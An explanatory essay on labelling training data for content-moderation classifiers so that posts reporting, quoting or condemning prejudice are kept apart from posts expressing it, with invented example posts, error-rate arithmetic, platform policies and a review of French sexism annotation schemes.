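# Labelling posts that report or condemn prejudice separately from posts that express it, in data for content-moderation classifiers

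## Why a post about prejudice looks like a prejudiced post

Online platforms have rules against hate speech, sexism, racism and similar abuse, but far too many posts for people to check by hand. They therefore rely on classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. A classifier learns what counts as sexist or racist from posts that people have labelled, and the labels often don't separate posts that express prejudice from posts that report it, though most readers would notice the difference at once. Suppose a man writes that women are too emotional to run a company, and a woman writes that her boss told her so. The two posts share most of their words, and if both are labelled "sexist" in the training data, the classifier will learn to flag both.

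People repeat hostile words for plenty of good reasons. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, mention users who argue back against hate, journalists and researchers who report on it, teachers, lawyers who have to quote it, and people giving testimony about their own lives. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.)

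### How a moderation classifier is made

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to find the personal attacks among 63 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, too few to learn much from, so they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for attacking others had posted around the time of their block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

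At least ten paid crowd workers, who had passed a short test, then labelled each comment. They disagreed a good deal. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Their votes can become a hard label, which keeps only the majority's answer, or a soft label, which keeps the split. If seven workers in ten call a comment an attack, its hard label is "attack" and its soft label is 0.7 attack and 0.3 not attack. Models trained on soft labels did better, even at predicting the majority's answer.

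The models themselves were simple. They cut each comment into n-grams, short runs of characters or words, and learned from the labels how much each fragment should count. In logistic regression, the simplest kind they tried, the arithmetic is:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and  score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x records whether a fragment appears in the comment, each w is the weight learned for that fragment, and b is a starting value. The second formula converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Fragments that appear mostly in comments labelled as attacks get positive weights, which raise the score. The classifier flags any comment that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. The best of these models matched the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

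On the questionnaire, workers who saw an attack could tick "Being reported or quoted", with "Bob said Henri sucks" as the example. Wulczyn and colleagues collected that answer but did not use it. Because the option was listed as a kind of attack, and the training labels recorded only attack or no attack, a quoted insult seems to have gone into the training data labelled as an attack.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The reviewers' decisions are used to train the model further, so a reviewer who wrongly removes a victim's account of abuse also adds a mislabelled example to the training data for the model's next version. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals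 happen automatically.

Moderation technology is changing quickly. Large language models had already replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, and the share was due to reach 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the highest-stakes decisions. Perspective, a scoring service that outside researchers have often tested, closes on December 31, 2026; its owner, Jigsaw, cites falling demand for a standalone tool. An operator can now give a language model the written rule instead of training it on a hundred thousand labelled comments. But someone still has to decide how the rule applies to a post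 that quotes an insult, and label posts accordingly to test whether the model applies it correctly.

### One claim in five posts

The table puts the claim about women and companies into five invented posts.

| Version | Post | Cues around the claim | Does the author put the claim forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Women are too emotional to run a company. | None | Yes |
| Quoted with approval | My uncle says "women are too emotional to run a company", and he's right. | Reporting verb, quotation marks, approving judgement | Yes |
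| Reported neutrally | A board member said on Tuesday that women are too emotional to run a company. | Reporting verb | No |
| Reported by its target | I asked about the promotion and my boss told me women are too emotional to run a company. | Reporting verb, first person | No |
| Condemned | It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company. | Reporting verb, rejecting judgement | No |

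All five contain the same eight words in the same order. In a model that adds up weights, those words contribute the same amount to every total. Only the surrounding words can lower the score, and "said" and "told" are of little help because they occur in every kind of post. The word "sexist" could even raise the score if the training data contain many quarrels in which people call each other sexist.

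The approving quotation expresses prejudice even though its reporting verb and quotation marks give it more formal signs of reporting than any of the other posts. The words "and he's right" show that the poster endorses the quoted view. A filter that exempted everything in quotation marks would miss this post and would still flag the woman's post reporting her boss, which has none.

These examples are tidier than what people tend to write. Someone who has just left the meeting is more likely to type "women are too emotional to run a company. ok boss, great chat". The first sentence is identical to the bare assertion, with no reporting verb or quotation marks, and only the sarcasm that follows shows whose opinion it is. Gligorić and colleagues note that informal writing often lacks quotation marks and italics. Wilson (2012) had the same difficulty when collecting sentences about language for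 *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage*. He considered using discussion boards but found the cues there too inconsistent, so he used Wikipedia articles, whose writers tend to mark quoted words.

The cues were unreliable even in Wikipedia articles. Wilson first searched for text in quotation marks, italics or bold that came shortly after one of 23 words, such as "say", "call", "word" or "term". Of the 1,164 passages he found, 1,082 (about 93%) were about language. He suspected that the short list was missing many cases, so he expanded it to several thousand words and phrases. The new search returned 2,393 passages, but only 629 (roughly a quarter) were about language. "Call" was among the best single cues, and was correct 80% of the time.

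Platforms sometimes rely on users to explain why they are repeating hate speech. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes an Instagram rule, as it stood in May 2024, that asked users to "express your intent clearly" when sharing hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness. Under that rule, the platform might allow such posts. The same review of moderation research notes that training labels usually record only "hate" or "not hate".

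### Use and mention

Philosophers of language have long distinguished using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Gligorić and colleagues take their definition of a mention from an earlier paper by Wilson. A token is a particular occurrence of a word, and a token or set of tokens t in a sentence counts as a mention "if t refers to a property of the token t". That property can be the spelling, the meaning or, in a quotation, who said it.

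By 2012 Wilson had reworded this to define a mention as language produced to draw attention to a property of the words. He tried to train annotators on the definition, but it was too abstract to apply consistently, so he replaced it with a substitution test. The annotator replaces the suspect words with "that word" or "that sentence" and checks whether the meaning survives. "My boss told me that sentence" still reports what the boss said, but replacing the bare assertion with "that sentence" leaves no claim about women.

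The test sorts four of the five posts correctly. It fails on the approving quotation, which counts as a mention even though the post's author agrees with the quoted words. *Uses of Mention*, a 1999 Harvard dissertation, argues that people often use and mention an expression at the same time, and that it is a mistake to think mentioning it cancels its ordinary use. Moderation therefore needs a narrower definition, in which a post mentions prejudice when its author refers to hostile words or claims without putting them forward. Applying this definition means judging whether the author's stance is endorsing, neutral or rejecting. *xList-Hate* (2026), a method that breaks the judgement of hate speech into a checklist, includes a separate item for stance, which asks whether the speaker advocates the message or only quotes, reports or criticises it.

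Sparing only posts whose authors disagree with the prejudice would protect posts that condemn it but not those that neutrally report it. "A board member said on Tuesday that women are too emotional to run a company" commits its author only to the claim that the board member said so. The author may agree, disagree, or simply be recording the remark. Belief is also an unreliable test for posts that express prejudice because, as Gligorić and colleagues observe, harmful language often takes the form of a question or hint that commits nobody to a claim. "Aren't women a bit emotional to run a company?" asserts nothing, but it still counts as a use because it expresses the prejudice.

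Even people working on this problem can easily conflate mentioning prejudice with disagreeing with it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds a test from pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. In its running example, one sentence says that a woman was called a certain slur, and the other says that calling a woman by that slur is wrong. The paper labels the first misogynistic and the second not. But going by the paper's own English translation, the first sentence only reports that somebody else used the slur. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to flag posts that report abuse unless they also condemn it.

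### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier for sexism has judged ten posts. The posts and the verdicts are invented; "harmful" means that the post expresses prejudice.

| | Post | Harmful? | Flagged? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women are too emotional to run a company. | Yes | Yes | True positive |
| 2 | My uncle says women are too emotional to run a company, and he's right. | Yes | Yes | True positive |
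| 3 | Never give a woman a job that needs a cool head. | Yes | Yes | True positive |
| 4 | She'd be happier at home with an apron on. | Yes | No | False negative |
| 5 | A board member said on Tuesday that women are too emotional to run a company. | No | No | True negative |
| 6 | My boss told me women are too emotional to run a company. | No | Yes | False positive |
| 7 | It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company. | No | Yes | False positive |
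| 8 | The bus was late again. | No | No | True negative |
| 9 | What a goal last night! | No | No | True negative |
| 10 | My sister's company has forty staff now. | No | No | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here two of six, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses, here one of four, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually harmful, here three of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here three of four, or 75%, and always equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.67 here. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, here about 0.70.

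Moving the threshold trades one error for another. A higher one spares more victims and critics and misses more abuse.

The overall false positive rate can also hide how often a classifier wrongly flags posts that mention prejudice. Both false positives in the table are among the three such posts (5, 6 and 7), so the rate for those is 67%, while the rate for the other harmless posts is zero. If we added 994 harmless posts about buses and football, and none were flagged, the overall rate would drop to 0.2%, but the same two posts would still be wrongly flagged, including the one by the woman reporting her boss. Real platforms resemble this second case much more than the first. In the random Wikipedia sample, more than 99 comments in 100 were not attacks. Measuring how a classifier treats reports and condemnations therefore requires counting them separately, which is possible only if they have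 been labelled separately.

### An error that researchers found early

Researchers had spotted this kind of false positive by 2018. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, combined several kinds of model and ran them on 223,549 Wikipedia comments and 24,783 tweets. The combination reached an F1 of about 0.79 on each dataset, a good result at the time. They then read 200 of the 1,581 Wikipedia comments that the system had wrongly flagged as toxic, and all 58 tweets it had wrongly flagged as hateful.

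They started from the kinds of error described in earlier studies and added a new one, "Quotations or references", because they kept finding it. It appeared in 17% of the sampled Wikipedia comments and 8% of the tweets. In their example, an editor reports deleting a comment that called Jews dumb, but puts no quotation marks around the offending words. Only "I deleted the" and "comment" showed that the editor was reporting the insult, and the classifier still misclassified the post.

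The figure for tweets is only rough, since 8% of 58 is about five. Swear words were a more common problem than mentions in both sets, appearing in 60% of the sampled Wikipedia false positives and 77% of the tweets. In the researchers' example, the writer is apologising and aims the swear word at himself or herself.

Van Aken and colleagues found a more worrying problem among the missed comments, which annotators had labelled toxic but the system had let pass. The researchers thought the label was wrong in 23% of the Wikipedia sample, and one common pattern was a commenter citing somebody else's abuse. One such comment told a fellow editor that there is never a reason to call another editor "an idiot". Because an annotator had labelled it toxic, the classifier's correct answer was scored as an error. A better model trained and scored on such labels would have learned to repeat the annotators'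 mistake.

Models have improved greatly since then. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's Hinglish test, a rule that flags every slur is right on only half of the sentences containing one, because the other half condemn the slur. The best of the simple trained models got both sentences right in 82% of the pairs, and a leading language model made no mistakes. But those sentences are short and built from templates. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax on 173 posts that quote hate speech to challenge it. The model still got 27 wrong, about 16%, at a similar rate whichever group the hate targeted. In its written explanations, it identified the quotation but still counted the derogatory phrase against the post. The model was evidently applying a definition of hate speech that includes any post repeating a hateful phrase, and better reading will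 not fix that unless someone first decides that the label should mean something else.

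## Deciding which reports and criticisms the label should spare

Before labelling starts, the dataset's builders have to decide whether the label records the words in a post, the author's stance towards them, or the harm the post is likely to do. The choice hardly matters for a post asserting that women are too emotional to run a company, because it contains a hostile claim, the author endorses that claim, and the post may well hurt somebody. The choice matters much more when a woman reports that her boss said this, because her post repeats the claim without endorsing it.

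### Words, stance or harm

A label for words records only whether a post contains a slur or hostile claim. Annotators can apply it quickly and will mostly agree, because they don't have to guess at a stranger's motives. It suits some jobs well, such as hiding slurs from young children, who arguably shouldn't see them in any context. But a classifier trained on it would flag the woman as readily as her boss, and a test using the same labels would score both flags as correct.

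A stance label records whether the author presents the hostile content as their own view. This is closest to what people usually mean when they call a post sexist. A classifier that learned it well would flag the uncle's remark quoted with "and he's right", and spare the news report and the condemnation. But annotators see only a few lines by a stranger, and sometimes they can't tell which stance the author takes. People who want to spread prejudice can also disguise it as reporting.

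A label for harm has the strongest justification in principle, because preventing harm is the main reason to have rules against hate speech. But much of the harm depends on things outside the post, such as whether it reaches twelve friends or two million strangers, and annotators rarely know these things. In practice they would probably record how upsetting they found the post. A classifier trained on those reactions might flag a harrowing account of abuse and pass a politely worded argument that women don't belong in boardrooms.

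### What the platforms require

The large platforms' rules mostly follow stance, but they expect the author to make it plain.

Facebook's allowance dates from 2015. According to *Scope Creep* (2023), a history of hate speech policies by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, the company acknowledged that people might share someone else's hate speech to raise awareness or educate others, and expected them to indicate that purpose clearly. In December 2024 Meta still required people to "clearly indicate their intent". Meta (2025) dates its rewrite of the policy to January 7 of that year. The version online in November 2026, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, allows people to share slurs or someone else's speech to condemn or report on it "where the speaker's intention is clear". If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. The new wording seems slightly more lenient, because context can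 make an intention clear even when the author doesn't state it. Meta restored one protest poem containing slurs after reviewers read it alongside the other images in the post.

The same page shows why a dataset should not simply copy a platform's decisions. Meta's policy used to ban describing women as household objects, but the current text no longer lists that comparison. Posts that annotators marked as violations under the old rule may now be permitted, but the rule change does not affect whether their authors endorsed the comparison.

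In early 2019, YouTube added an exception for hate speech whose primary purpose was educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. The Future of Free Speech found that by the middle of that year, users had to state the educational context in the video itself. YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, as it stood in July 2026, keeps both the exception and this requirement. Creators can supply the context by condemning, refuting or satirising the hate speech, or by including opposing views, but supplying it only in the title or description is not enough. The policy also covers comments.

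Reviewers at YouTube first decide whether the material breaks a rule, then whether the context excuses it. Under the company's guidance, a video that quotes a person calling for racial violence and condemns the call is more likely to qualify for an exception than one that shows the call "without more context". YouTube makes a separate exception for material in the public interest, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches. A politician's hateful speech may therefore stay up without added commentary where the same words from a private person would not.

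TikTok's rules that took effect on September 13, 2025 allow criticism and satire of hateful acts or ideologies, and documentary or educational content that raises awareness of hate. A seemingly neutral quotation from a hateful organisation or individual "must make clear that there is no intent to promote it". These rules appear in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general. The preceding version had the same requirement for quotations (TikTok, 2024). TikTok was due to replace the 2025 rules on September 24, 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the text.

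TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024) listed counterspeech among the public-interest exceptions, alongside documentary and satire. The harassment rule that the company applied in May 2026, set out in TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), forbids answering abuse with "retaliatory harassment" but exempts counterspeech that does not harass.

| Platform and date of rules | What it allows | A quotation with no comment |
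|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2026 | Sharing slurs or others' speech to condemn or report it, if the intention is clear; satire | Meta may remove it, because the intention is unclear |
| YouTube, July 2026 | Hate speech with condemning, refuting, educational or similar context in the video or audio | Unlikely to qualify, unless it is in the public interest |
| TikTok, September 2025 | Criticism, satire, documentary and educational content | Breaks the rules if it comes from a hateful organisation or individual; for other speakers, no exemption clearly fits |

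On all three platforms, an author who quotes a post without comment risks being treated as hateful. That may be reasonable for a platform, where someone has to bear the consequences of doubt, but it is a poor way to label data. An annotator who marks every unclear quotation as hateful records a policy for handling doubt as if it were a fact about the author, and a classifier trained on those labels cannot distinguish the two. It is better to label such posts "unclear" and let the operator decide how to handle them.

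YouTube and TikTok also protect victims less explicitly than critics and documentary makers, because their hate speech rules do not list personal testimony as an exception. A woman describing what her boss said has to fit under "educational" or "raises awareness", or hope that the moderator reads her tone as criticism. The moderator is often an automated system. TikTok (2025) reported that automation identified and carried out more than 85% of its removals for rule violations.

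### The argument that repetition does harm

Some philosophers think that repeating a slur is wrong whatever the speaker's stance. Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore hold the strictest version of this view. They argue, as Tenchini (2021) explains in *Words in Motion*, that a slur adds no derogatory meaning to the neutral word for the same group. It offends because it is prohibited, and the prohibition covers any mention of the word, even in quotation marks. On this account, if Ann calls Paul a slur and John repeats the word when telling a friend what she said, John also breaks the prohibition and is responsible for the offence in his own sentence.

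Christopher Hom and Robert May reach the opposite conclusion. They hold that contempt is part of a slur's literal meaning, so the word means roughly "a member of this group, and despicable for it". On their view, John has said only that Ann called Paul despicable, and she alone is to blame. Alessandro Capone takes a middle position, holding Ann mainly responsible and John slightly at fault for not leaving the word out.

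These theories make different, testable predictions about what listeners will think of John. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) presents three studies. An earlier abstract of the work, *That's what he said* (Bianchi, Cepollaro and Sulpizio, 2018), describes the design. Participants in Italy rated offensiveness online on a scale from 1 to 7. In the pilot they rated slurs, neutral labels and ordinary insults as single words, and in the next study they rated sentences of the form "X is a P". The last study compared direct statements with reports such as "Y said that X is a P".

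Reporting made slurs less offensive but did not make them harmless. As single words, slurs offended people more than ordinary insults did, but in the four-word sentence "X is a P", the insults were unexpectedly more offensive. This reversal is a problem for anyone who hopes to label posts from a list of words ranked by severity.

Tenchini gives percentages from a simpler questionnaire, which a student had prepared for an undergraduate thesis. In it, 121 Italian undergraduates judged how offensive Ann was towards Paul when she used one slur for gay men, and how offensive John was when he reported it. The possible answers were "yes, very much", "yes", "moderately", "not much" and "no". Adding up the answers gives the following shares.

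| Students who found the speaker… | Ann, using the slur | John, reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or very offensive | 84% | 34% |
| At least moderately offensive | 96% | 55% |
| Offensive to any degree | 99% | 67% |

When the students compared the two speakers, 66% thought Ann was more offensive, 4% thought John was, and 29% said both were offensive. Anderson and Lepore's theory can't easily explain why the students found John so much less offensive than Ann, and Hom and May's can't explain why a third of the students still found him offensive or very offensive.

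The table also shows the weakness of labels based on harm. Suppose these students were annotators and the majority's answer became the hard label. If the label means "offensive or very offensive", John's report counts as harmless. If it means "at least moderately offensive", his report gets the same label as Ann's insult. The students' answers are the same either way, so the cut-off decides whether reports count as abuse. A dataset builder could easily choose a cut-off without noticing this effect.

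Quotation marks can also affect how offensive a reported slur seems. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024), in *Slurs in quarantine*, compared several ways of reporting the same words. All of them reduced the offence without removing it, but a slur in indirect speech, without quotation marks, offended people more than one in a direct quotation. The researchers suggest that speakers use the marks to distance themselves from the word. If so, people who leave out the marks because they are typing quickly, as many do in informal posts, will seem more complicit than they are.

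All this evidence concerns how offensive people judge a sentence to be, which is not the same as harm. PsyPost's *when reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes an experiment that measured something closer to harm. Gay participants listened to recordings that included reclaimed slurs, and their mood fell as much as it did after hostile speech, although neither kind of recording increased internalised homophobia. So a slur can hurt people even when the speaker means no harm. The drop was short-term, though, and a reclaimed slur in a recording is quite different from a victim's account in a post.

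Another argument about repetition applies even when there are no slurs. Quoting a hateful group carries its message to people who would not otherwise have seen it, whatever the person quoting thinks of it. TikTok (2024) gave this reason for restricting quotations, observing that other people often amplify the ideas of violent and hateful actors. The argument is good for an extremist group's manifesto but weak for a remark made in a private office, because an employee who complains about her boss's remark is unlikely to win support for his views.

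### The cost of silencing testimony

Removing reports of prejudice hurts the people the rules are meant to protect. Those who hear the most abuse have the most to report, so a classifier that flags reports will disproportionately flag their posts by mistake. If an employee posts about a prejudiced remark her boss made in a meeting, she loses the post and perhaps her account, while the boss is unaffected because he posted nothing. Such mistakes also harm critics, teachers and historians. Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute, which has little sympathy for loopholes, grants in *For Educational Purposes Only* that educators had a legitimate grievance. It argues that platforms must leave room for teaching about the Nazis because people more easily forget events that they cannot discuss.

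A victim can't always report prejudice without repeating it. If he used a slur, she can write the first letter and some asterisks, or say "he used a slur", and may lose little. Tenchini makes a similar point about John, who could have chosen a neutral word or added that Ann's was offensive. But the exact words are often the evidence, and "he said something nasty" is easy to dismiss. The victim also has to know about the masking convention before she posts, probably while upset. And masking doesn't help with a claim like "women are too emotional to run a company", which contains no word to mask, so she has to either repeat what he said or not report it.

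This harm is hard to measure. Researchers can count wrongly removed posts if someone reviews them, but they can't count the draft a woman deletes because her last post was removed. Evidence that repeating prejudiced remarks offends people is easier to collect, but it shouldn't get more weight for that reason.

Neither argument wins outright, but they call for different remedies. If the problem is that readers see a painful word, the platform can cover the post with a warning or restrict it to adults. YouTube may do this even with videos that qualify for an exception. Neither measure requires calling the author prejudiced. A dataset can support both aims by recording whether a post contains a slur in one label and the author's stance in another. The operator can then use the stance label to decide whether the post belongs to the positive class, and the slur label to decide when a warning might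 help. With a single "hateful" label, the operator has to choose between readers who would rather not see the word and victims who need to repeat it.

### Condemnation that is not sincere

If reports and condemnations of prejudice are spared, some people will pretend to be reporting or condemning it. OHPI says that neo-Nazis now exploit YouTube's educational exception to post material glorifying Hitler. Such abuse is a better reason to label stance carefully than to go back to labelling words, because word labels don't distinguish a neo-Nazi's post from a history teacher's.

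Annotators make a mistake when they take an author's description of a post at face value. If they mark every post containing the phrase "for educational purposes" as harmless, a classifier that adds up word weights will learn a negative weight for the phrase, and anyone can then lower a post's score by typing it. The training data need examples in which the phrase introduces a real lesson and examples in which it introduces propaganda, each labelled according to what the rest of the post does.

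So annotators should judge a post by what the author adds to the quoted material, whether any criticism engages with the claim, and what the caption, hashtags and earlier messages in the thread show. TikTok (2024) took this approach to doxxing, the malicious publication of personal information. Because intent "can be subjective", the company looked at "objective indicators" such as captions and hashtags. Similarly, YouTube allows a documentary about how theories of human difference have changed to include theories of inferiority, but doesn't allow one claiming that science supports those theories today. A disclaimer wouldn't distinguish the two films, since both could carry the same one.

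Annotators judge the stance a post shows, which may differ from what its author privately believes. They should label an insincere condemnation as a condemnation if it shows no sign of insincerity, since readers will also take it as one. If the same account posts a hundred such condemnations, each quoting the prejudice at length, the pattern is evidence about the account, and a moderator can act on it at the account level. Guessing at hidden motives in each post would bring back the problem that stance labels are supposed to solve, because annotators would suspect some kinds of author more than others.

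### A decision table

The table applies this approach to five difficult kinds of post, all invented. "Yes" puts a post in the positive class.

A bare quotation names the speaker but adds no comment, so the poster's stance is unclear. Readers can't tell an ironic repetition from a sincere claim if it has no attribution or sign of mockery, so the annotator has to label it as an assertion.

A post that condemns one prejudice while expressing another needs a separate label for each. If a post condemns sexism but insults an ethnic group, a classifier for sexism should not flag it, but a classifier for hate speech in general should.

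| Kind of post | Example | Does the author express prejudice? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare quotation | "Women are too emotional to run a company." (Our chairman, Tuesday) | Unclear; keep it out of the positive class and mark it as unclear | An approving or critical caption, or the message it answers |
| News report | A board member said on Tuesday that women are too emotional to run a company. Two colleagues have resigned. | No | Added remarks that defend the claim as true |
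| Victim's account | I asked about the promotion and my boss told me women are too emotional to run a company. | No, even without an explicit judgement | The author going on to agree with the boss |
| Condemnation that insults another group | It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company, but immigrants are all backward like that. | Sexism: no. Prejudice against immigrants: yes | For the second answer, evidence that the author is quoting someone else's insult |
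| Ironic repetition | women are too emotional to run a company. ok boss, great chat | No, because the second sentence mocks the first | Removing the mockery, with nothing in the thread to replace it: then yes |

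## Schemes that count reports of sexism as sexist content

The decision table above excludes a woman's report of her boss's sexist remark from the positive class, along with a post condemning him. Two annotation schemes for sexism instead put both kinds of post in the same category as sexist remarks, and separate the three only at a second level. This does no harm as long as people use both levels, but the first level also provides a yes-or-no label that is easy to use by itself.

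### Direct, descriptive and reported assertions

Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) set out the older of the two schemes in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"* (ACL is a computational linguistics conference). Their position is in the subtitle, "Reported Sexist Acts are Not Sexist".

In his speech-act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people can do different things with the same content. "Paul is cleaning up his room" is a claim, "Is Paul cleaning up his room?" is a question, and "Paul, clean up your room!" is an order. Chiril and colleagues apply this theory to sexist content and rank assertions by how strongly each is likely to affect its recipient.

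A direct assertion is addressed to its target, usually as "you". For example, someone tells a woman that they will never agree with her about football because she is a woman. This presses her to accept the claim or answer it, so the researchers expect it to have the strongest effect, as an insult does. A descriptive assertion is about a woman, or women in general, in the third person. One post says that Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, should clean the city's streets herself because women love cleaning. Nobody in particular has to respond, so the effect may be weaker. A reported assertion recounts or denounces sexism that somebody experienced, as when a woman writes that her boss asked who would cook for her husband while she was away. Her readers witness the remark but are not its targets. The researchers also say that people who pass on a claim don't vouch for it, just as "I heard that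 you were coming too" doesn't guarantee that you are coming.

They conclude that direct and descriptive assertions are really sexist, while reports merely have sexist content. The conclusion is right, but the argument doesn't quite support it. In another of their examples, a woman tweets that she dozed off on the metro and woke to find the hand of the man beside her on her leg. She asserts all of this as true. Her disapproving stance toward what the man did makes the tweet harmless, and whom she is addressing has little to do with it.

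The scheme puts these two questions on a single scale, so some posts don't clearly fit one label. "My uncle says women are too emotional to run a company, and he's right" has the reporting verb that the researchers list as a sign of a report, but its author endorses the claim. The scheme also uses one label for both reports and condemnations, so a tweet objecting to a commentator's remarks about Theresa May's shoes and boots counts as a report, as does the woman's story about the metro.

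### Labelling 11,834 tweets

The tweets date from October 2017 to May 2018. Chiril and colleagues searched for words such as "femme" (woman), politicians' names, and hashtags under which women shared their experiences, including #balancetonporc ("squeal on your pig"), the French #MeToo. The hashtags were about as common in tweets without sexist content as in tweets with it, so their presence didn't indicate which kind a tweet was.

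The annotators were five master's students in communication and gender, three women and two men. They practised on 300 tweets, which the researchers then discarded, and all five labelled the same 1,000 tweets so that the researchers could measure agreement. The annotators could label each tweet direct, descriptive, reporting, non-sexist or "no decision". They used "no decision" for tweets that made no sense without their context or whose sexism was in a photo, video or link. The researchers dropped 1,053 undecided tweets, about 8% of the total, and kept 11,834.

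The average kappa was 0.72 when the researchers counted only three categories (sexist content, non-sexist and no decision) and 0.71 when they counted all five. If the students had found it hard to tell reports from sexist remarks, the second figure should have been clearly lower, so making the distinction that matters most for moderation seems to have barely reduced agreement. The students were specialists with the same training, though, and less careful annotators might do worse. The kappa is also weak evidence about direct assertions, because there were so few of them.

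| Label | Tweets | Share of the sexist content |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 | 1% |
| Descriptive | 780 | 19% |
| Reporting | 3,222 | 80% |
| All sexist content | 4,047 | 100% |
| Non-sexist | 7,787 | – |

### A perfect detector with a precision of 20%

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on the broad label "sexist content", and it flags all 4,047 tweets with that label and no others. Measured against those labels, its precision, recall and F1 are all 100%. A platform then uses it to remove sexist tweets.

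Of the 4,047 flagged tweets, only the 825 direct and descriptive ones are themselves sexist. The other 3,222 report or denounce sexism. Precision for the purpose of removal is therefore 20%. Recall is still 100%, but F1 falls to 0.34. The false positive rate is 29%, since the classifier flags 3,222 of the 11,009 harmless tweets, and for reports alone it is 100%. Better engineering can't help, and a classifier that missed some of the reports would wrongly remove fewer tweets.

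The figure of 20% owes a lot to the hashtags, which brought in exactly the kind of story that the classifier wrongly flags. If there are r reports for every sexist post, the precision of a perfect detector of sexist content is:

precision = 1 / (1 + r)

In this corpus r, the number of reports per sexist post, is 3.9. Precision would be 50% if reports and sexist posts were equally common, and 80% if there were one report for every four sexist posts. Posts on an ordinary day may well include far fewer reports than this corpus does. But r will rise whenever many women describe their experiences at once, as they did in late 2017, so the classifier's precision would be lowest at the times when its mistakes mattered most.

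In their companion paper, *An Annotated Corpus for Sexism Detection in French Tweets* (2020), Chiril and colleagues told annotators that reports of sexism must not count as sexist for moderation. Yet they trained every classifier in that paper only to separate sexist content, including reports, from everything else. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.76, and a platform that used it to remove tweets would have removed reports. An engineer who hadn't read the guidelines couldn't have learned this from the score.

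### What the classifiers managed in 2020

In the other paper, Chiril and colleagues go further and train classifiers to recognise reports. They used BERT, then a standard language model, and replaced each link with the title of the page it led to, each emoji with a description in words, and words for places, such as "metro" and "office", with a general location tag. Replacing the place words produced their best three-class model, probably because women who report harassment often mention where it happened.

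Its results on the test tweets were as follows. "Sexist" here covers direct and descriptive assertions.

| Class | Test tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sexist | 1,532 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Reporting | 663 | 0.633 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
| Sexist | 188 | 0.532 | 0.392 | 0.452 |

The model found about 74 of the 188 sexist tweets (a recall of 0.392) and missed the other 114. Its precision of 0.532 means that it labelled about 139 tweets as sexist, about 65 of them wrongly. Even if all 65 were reports, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the 663 reports, whereas the perfect detector of sexist content would have flagged them all. Removing only the tweets flagged by the model with the extra class would therefore leave up at least 90% of the reports, but also most of the sexist tweets.

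The low recall may be due to the training data rather than the scheme. The training set had 2,559 reports but only 637 sexist tweets, and the researchers suggest that this shortage could explain the weak performance. They tried to produce more sexist examples by swapping sexist words for similar ones, but the results were inconclusive.

They also tried two models in sequence. The first separated sexist content from everything else, and the second separated reports from the rest of what the first had flagged. The overall F1 was 0.717, better than the three-class model's 0.655. The scores for the separate classes look much better, at 0.942 for reports, 0.791 for sexist tweets and 0.882 for non-sexist ones.

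Those three numbers average 0.87, so they can't describe the same test as the 0.717. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that the second model was tested only on tweets that the first had flagged. Sexist tweets that the first model missed would then not count against the second. Suppose the first model flags 72% of sexist tweets, the paper's recall for sexist content as a whole, and the second labels 82% of those correctly. Together they would correctly label only 59% of sexist tweets. Of these figures, only the overall 0.717 can fairly be compared with the three-class result.

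Many of the misclassified reports had no reporting verb or quotation marks. One gave a politician's name and a colon, then his remark that Ségolène Royal's blue robe reminded him of his cleaning lady. Others used irony to denounce sexism.

### The same tweet under EXIST

EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) is an annual competition, begun in 2021, in which research teams build classifiers for the same data. More than a hundred teams have entered in each of the last two years. The simplest task is to decide whether a tweet is sexist, and a tweet counts as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation, or "criticizes a sexist behavior" (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of EXIST 2025*). Since 2023, another task has been to sort the sexist tweets into three classes by the author's intention.

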